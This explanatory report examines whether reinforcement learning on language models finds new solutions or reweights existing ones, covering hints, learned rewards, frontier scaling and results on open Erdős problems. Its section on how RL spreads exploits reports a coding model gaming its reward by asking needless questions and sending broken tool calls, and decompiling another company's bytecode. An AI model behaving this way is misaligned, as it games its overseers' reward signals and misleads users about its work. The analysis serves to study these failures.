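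Two existing problems can be composed into one whose final answer is the known answer to the second, so the verifier needs no new solutions. The model generates all the rollouts. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 30.5% after training on composed problems, compared with 23.3% after GRPO on the original problems. Moving gradually from single problems to chains of three raised the score to 37.9%. When the number of training problems was held at 12,000, the score was 27.3%, so part of the gain came from having more problems.

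The largest reported gain is less convincing because the larger model's ordinary run may have gone badly. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% after training on composed problems and 25.2% after training on the originals, but the smaller 14-billion-parameter model had reached 34.4% with the originals. All these scores measure average single-attempt accuracy, so they show that composed problems make RL more effective, but not that such problems widen coverage.

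### Part of a solution in the prompt

If the model can't find the start of a solution, a researcher can supply it. In privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), Qu and colleagues put the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt and tell the model to continue from there. They try openings of several lengths and choose the shortest that lets the starting model succeed at least once. If none works, they use an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts include these hints, and the other half contain the same problems without them.

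The model writes every rollout and never trains to reproduce the hint, so each update remains on-policy. But the hint changes which answers are likely. In the earlier two-step example, where the model gets each step right 1% of the time, a hint that supplies the first step raises the success rate from 0.01% to 1%. If training then raises the success rate on the second step to 80%, the overall success rate without the hint becomes 0.8%, which is high enough for ordinary RL to continue without the hint.

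Qu and colleagues trained on 256 of their hard problems and added 1,000 easier ones in some runs. They also tested the models on HMMT 2025, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems: pass@1 / pass@16 | HMMT 2025: pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% / 7.4% | 29.1% / 53.0% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% / 32.9% | 31.0% / 63.8% |
| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% / 42.5% | 37.8% / 67.5% |
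| Hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2% / 25.1% | 37.0% / 60.1% |
| The same, with hints | 14.0% / 36.4% | 40.5% / 70.4% |
| Imitating the human solutions | 2.0% / 12.4% | 24.5% / 48.1% |

The test prompts included no hints, so what the model learned with hints carried over to prompts without them. The 9.6-point difference in pass@16 on the hard problems is about 25 problems.

Ordinary RL, however, accounts for most of the rise from 7.4% to 42.5%. The starting model could also solve some of the problems. It had failed each one 128 times but solved 7.4% of them within 16 new attempts, as one would expect when researchers select problems because the model failed them. The hard problems were also training problems, so a model could improve on them by memorising answers. That objection doesn't apply to the HMMT results, which show gains from hints whether or not training included 1,000 easier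 problems. On AIME 2025, hints made almost no difference once training included the easier problems.

To test how hints help, Qu and colleagues forbade the model to repeat or refer to the hint while it continued the solution. The model then did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them. They conclude that the model has to revisit the hint's steps to connect them with reasoning it could have started on its own. This fits the two-step example, in which practicing the second step doesn't help if the model never completes the first.

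Easier problems do not always work as stepping stones to harder ones. In the table, adding 1,000 easier problems cut accuracy on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which updates on problems that already earn rewards slow progress on the rest. In an experiment with just two problems, an easy problem slightly sped up learning of a closely related hard one, while an equally easy but unrelated problem slowed it greatly. That agrees with the DELTA experiments, where practice helped only if it taught the right skill.

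Written feedback on a failed attempt, such as an error message or a reviewer's comment, can be used in training in the same way. The model reads the feedback in its prompt and writes the next attempt itself, but the new information comes from the source of the feedback. As with hints, the important test is whether the model later succeeds without it.

Qu and colleagues expect hints to fail on problems for which the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because it could not use even a correct opening to a solution.

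### Another model's answers as rollouts

LUFFY goes further and adds a complete outside solution to the group as if the model had sampled it. If the model's own seven rollouts fail and the outside solution is correct, that solution gets an advantage of +2.65, and the group produces an update that it otherwise would not have. The method is not strictly on-policy because the model did not write all the rollouts.

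Theory suggests that taking some training samples from a teacher can remove the barrier. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis, the training time depends on how likely the source of the samples is to give the correct response, and that source need not be the model in training. If half the samples come from a teacher that gives the correct response half the time, the probability that a sample is correct is at least 25%, however weak the student is.

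In practice, training on a teacher's samples has to account for the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the model's. A policy gradient corrects for this difference by multiplying each update by the ratio of the model's probability to the teacher's. If the teacher chooses a token 90% of the time and the model chooses it 1% of the time, the ratio is about 0.01, so the correction nearly eliminates the update where the model has the most to learn. Without the correction, training pushes the model to imitate text that may be very unlike its own. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's method works best without the correction, but their setup has frozen features and one correct response per prompt.

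Qu and colleagues tried LUFFY with human-written solutions to their hard problems but could not get it to train stably. Plain imitation of those solutions also did badly, as the last row of the table shows. The reason may be style, since people write short solutions and the model reasons at length. Imitating another model's long solutions worked much better in the distillation comparison by Yue and colleagues. The failure is therefore evidence against training this model on human solutions, not against learning from a teacher in general.

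### Process rewards in practice

The theoretical case for rewarding intermediate steps depends on a judge that is right about every step. On real problems, developers have had to train a judge or find tasks where each step can be checked automatically.

Results with learned reward models are mixed. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO worked better when the reward model scored each step than when it scored only the whole answer. The later *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models, which score individual steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. It reports that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether one was correct, and warns that a model trained this way would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

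Program tests avoid most of these difficulties, and the partial-credit stage on the HAS puzzles is the clearest case in which a finer reward led to discovery, though that reward scored finished programs rather than individual steps. Composed problems are a weaker substitute for scoring steps. A wrong answer to the first part usually makes the final answer wrong, so an ordinary verifier indirectly checks an intermediate result. *Composition-RL* calls this implicit process supervision. It can't help if the model never solves the whole problem, because the verifier doesn't identify which part failed.

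### Preserving coverage and extending it

The best evidence on preserving coverage comes from representation-based bonuses, which kept pass@k at about the starting model's level up to 256 attempts, and from Zhou's safeguard. In both methods the model generates its own rollouts without outside solutions, so the fall in coverage seems to come largely from current training recipes.

The evidence that better exploration extends coverage is weaker, partly because the tests use too few attempts. POPE raised pass@16 on HMMT well above the starting model's level, but redistributing probability over existing solutions could produce the same gain. To show that hints add solutions, researchers would have to give the starting model hundreds or thousands of attempts on the same test problems.

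Few of the gains have been independently checked. Two teams found that entropy bonuses were unstable or ineffective, and two teams using different formulas found that more selective bonuses improved on GRPO. Pass@k training improved results on puzzles but worsened them on Qu and colleagues' hard problems, where successes were much rarer. Qu and colleagues report similar preliminary results for their own method, POPE, in a second software framework. Other groups have trained models with partial solutions, subgoals or plans in the prompt, which supports the general idea but does not replicate POPE's gains on problems that a model has failed 128 times.

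## Whether the findings hold for learned rewards and frontier systems

Nearly all the experiments so far used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems whose answers a program can check. Commercial systems can be far larger, and people often ask them for work that a program can't check in this way, such as a tactful letter or a clear explanation. Either difference could change how much RL adds to what a model can already do.

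### Rewards learned from human preferences

Where no verifier exists, developers often train a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers usually fit its score r so that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time. RL then trains the language model to score highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

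A reward model has to generalise from judgements that often conflict, whereas a verifier applies one fixed rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. They also warn that language models can exploit errors in the reward model's scores.

Learned rewards make it easier for training to start. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so GRPO can learn from a group even if every answer in it is poor. If seven rollouts score 0.31 and one scores 0.34, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group and a verifier had scored them. The slightly higher score may reflect real progress, as partial credit did on the HAS puzzles, or it may be an error in the reward model.

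### RL as a Bayesian update

With rewards of 1 and 0, a model can maximise its expected reward by giving any mixture of correct answers. A reward model usually scores one answer above all the others, so a model maximises its expected reward only by always giving that answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captures human preferences perfectly can prevent it, because any probability on the second-best answer lowers the expected reward. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code generation that found less fluent and less varied text after RL.

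A KL penalty changes the target of training. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a weight for the new evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum of KL-penalised RL, derived earlier, has this form, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight. Training approximates the posterior, which is the updated distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty makes the update modest.

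Even this ideal update preserves less variety with a learned reward than with a verifier. Suppose the starting model gives two good answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 2.1. The update makes the second answer 2.7 times as common as the first at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as common at β = 0.01. A verifier that accepts both would leave them equally common at any β.

The Bayesian reading seems to favour the redistribution view, since the posterior only reweights the starting model's answers. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence between RL and Bayesian inference to simulate RL for agents whose parameters developers can't change. But as the earlier calculations showed, reweighting can make a very rare solution reliable, provided that training reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the target distribution from approximating it.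 The target is wrong if the reward model scores bad answers too highly, and even with the right target, an RL run will miss it if it never samples the good answers.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty accounts for the success of RLHF. They say that RL degrades the text without the penalty, while other methods that minimise a similar divergence work well. This argument applies poorly to RLVR. Sun and colleagues' model learned the HAS puzzles without a KL penalty, and coverage barely changed in the first 150 steps of the penalty-free runs by Yue and colleagues.

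A KL penalty also does not correct a flawed reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding that, at the same distance from the starting model, an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward, the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

### How RL spreads an exploit

Developers can also take rewards from users' behaviour. According to daily.dev's summary of a post by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, the company converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and ships a new version every five hours. The model's edits stayed in users' code more often (up 2.28%), and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, and to send broken tool calls (faulty instructions to the editor) because this avoided negative rewards.

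Such behaviour spreads because the policy gradient makes actions with above-average reward more likely. Suppose that on hard requests, 30% of edits receive +1 and 70% receive −1, for an average of −0.4. A broken tool call, which receives 0, is then better than average and becomes more common. On easy requests, where 90% of edits succeed, the average is +0.8 and a broken call is worse than average. The model could therefore learn to break its tool calls mainly when it is likely to fail.

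RL reinforces an exploit in the same way as an honest solution. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 0.01% of attempts and exploits the verifier in 0.1%. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum solves it honestly 9% of the time and exploits the verifier 87% of the time. Both become about 870 times as common, so the exploit remains ten times as common as the honest solution.

An exploit can also spread faster than an honest solution because the same trick may work on many problems. If a model uses a trick in 0.1% of rollouts, a training batch of 128 prompts with eight rollouts each will contain about one example of it, on average. An honest solution to one hard problem can be reinforced only when that problem is in the batch.

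Testing the starting model may miss exploits that RL could later reinforce. If none of 1,024 samples contains an exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 0.29%. At that rate, 400 training steps with 1,024 rollouts each would produce about 1,200 exploits.

Cursor found problems in the RL training of its later model, Composer 2.5, and writes that they show large-scale RL requires increasing care. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that in one case the model decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Each step is a standard programming technique, so the exploit may be a new combination of familiar skills, like many of the legitimate discoveries in controlled experiments. We would need to know how often the model did this before RL to call it a discovery.

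Exploits can also be mistaken for new solutions. If a trained model passes tests that the starting model failed 1,024 times, it may have learned either to solve the problem or to pass the tests without solving it. Ruling out the second explanation requires a stronger verifier or a close reading of the answers.

### How much RL frontier developers use

Most developers of frontier systems publish little about their RL runs, but Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. It also reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining. Limits found in runs of a few hundred steps on small models may not apply at this scale.

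The main public claim about OpenAI comes from outside analysts at SemiAnalysis. They say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL computation. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Even if the claim is true, the gains may not all come from on-policy RL, because post-training can also include imitation of written solutions.

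More computation also brings diminishing returns. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL training needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation per answer. If the same relation held for Composer 1.5, 20 times more RL would raise benchmark scores only as much as about 4.5 times more computation per answer. The comparison is limited to benchmark scores and doesn't show whether either kind of scaling adds new solutions.

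Reinforcement learning on frontier tasks is expensive partly because the tasks are long. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take over a million tokens per attempt. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per million tokens, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it provides 0.08 bits. Frontier developers can run more rollouts than academic researchers, but each rollout on such a task takes far more compute than one on a school mathematics problem. A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will find rare solutions.

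The most relevant published result is in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on code, and then trained it with RL on a large set of coding tasks. On held-out tasks, both the average score and the best score among K attempts rose throughout RL. The report contrasts this with claims that RL only concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce.

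The result is good evidence that large-scale RL can improve accuracy without reducing coverage. It is weaker evidence that RL discovers new solutions, because shifting probability among existing solutions can also raise best-of-K scores.

Cursor's results also show how hard it is to separate the effects of RL from those of pretraining. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the loss in continued pretraining (predicting text more accurately) improved the results of the RL that followed. Part of a gain measured after RL may therefore depend on knowledge the model acquired during continued pretraining.

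### Open problems in mathematics

The most striking results from frontier systems are solutions to problems that no person had solved. Many are hard to evaluate because, as the mathematician Terence Tao has complained, companies announce successes and leave out failures. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

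The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The final check ran separately from the model's workspace and rejected proofs that changed the statement or assumed the result, which largely rules out exploits. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, including OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. One of the two conjectures is about how many colours are needed to colour a graph, which is a network of linked points, so that linked points have different colours. The conjecture was that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part was very close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are enough when the finite parts are close enough to needing only two.

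In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra solved three more conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (graph colouring) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 (sets with distinct sums) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
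| 548 (trees inside graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (density of graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model could reliably solve the first two conjectures. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of conjecture 74 and three among the four proofs of 126, so RL had not left the model with a single method for each problem. The failures are weaker evidence about the model's limits, because it failed another 56 conjectures only two to five times each, and even five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

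By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that OpenAI published on 6 October from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so dividing 372 by 4,000 would not give the model's success rate.

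Mathematicians have not verified the whole collection. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or repairable, but some probably contain errors.

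The results show that a system trained with RL can produce solutions people have not already written down. Most supporters of the redistribution view can accept this, because their claim is about what the starting model could sample.

### Why new theorems don't isolate the effect of RL

A theorem can be new to mathematics even if the model that RL started from could have found the same proof with enough samples and a proof checker. Conversely, RL might teach a model to prove a textbook theorem that its starting model always failed to prove, and that would count as discovery.

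Researchers need the starting model's success rate to tell these cases apart, but OpenAI has not released the model that GPT-6 Astra's RL started from. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor substitute, because the two may differ in pretraining as well as RL. GPT-5.6 Sol also had only one attempt at each conjecture.

Search and tools add to the uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra could run programs, test partial proofs in Lean, hand parts of the work to copies of itself and consult 476,000 mathematics papers. Its successful attempts on conjecture 74 took 5 to 19 hours, so one attempt can contain many failed ideas and corrections and is closer to a long search than to one sampled answer. On a different set of open conjectures, the copies and the papers made no difference to accuracy, but they may matter more on the Erdős problems.

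A solution that looks new may also owe more to pretraining than it appears to. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

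OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how long that can take. Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct, but several told NPR that they had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Others had already been close to a solution, and two of them alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. Infobae reports that the company denied this.

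Some results may not have needed the new model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes a user who says that agents built on released models had already solved some of the problems in the October collection. If so, the older models could already solve those problems, and someone only had to pose them and pay for the attempt.

### What a laboratory could publish

A laboratory could settle much of this without releasing a model. It could run its checkpoint from just before RL and the final model on the same problems, then publish the number of attempts and successes for each. Several comparisons would separate the effects that frontier results now combine.

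| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Model before and after RL, with the same tools and token budget | The total effect of RL |
| Model before RL, with and without brief fine-tuning on tool use and answer format | Failures caused by unfamiliarity with the tools or format |
| Final model writing one answer, and working as an agent | The effect of search and tools |
| Final model and a checkpoint from early in the same RL run | The effect of longer RL |

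The second comparison matters because a model that has only been pretrained may be unable to work as an agent. It could fail every Erdős problem for that reason, and RL would then appear to have taught mathematics the model had already learned in pretraining.

The Erdős problems are too expensive for a test with many attempts. GPT-6 Astra's successes on conjecture 74 cost about $159 on average, and at that price 1,024 attempts at a single problem would cost about $163,000. Easier unpublished theorems with Lean proofs would be more practical. At $1 per attempt, 1,024 attempts at each of 100 problems would cost about $102,000, less than half the combined cost of the additional Erdős attempts and the benchmark run. Researchers would then need to confirm any apparent discovery with fresh samples, as in the protocol described earlier.

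The laboratory would also have to publish its failures, as Sutherland has asked OpenAI to do for the thousands of problems its model did not solve. For each discovery, the laboratory could search its pretraining data for the main steps of the proof and report what earlier fine-tuning had covered. It should say whether the RL run used only pass-or-fail rewards or added hints, partial credit or another model's solutions.

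The same before-and-after counts would be useful for exploits. Cursor could report how often Composer 2.5 decompiled programs in this way before RL, at several points during training and at the end. Those figures would show whether RL amplified a habit that testing could have detected or turned an exploit that the earlier model almost never used into a reliable one.
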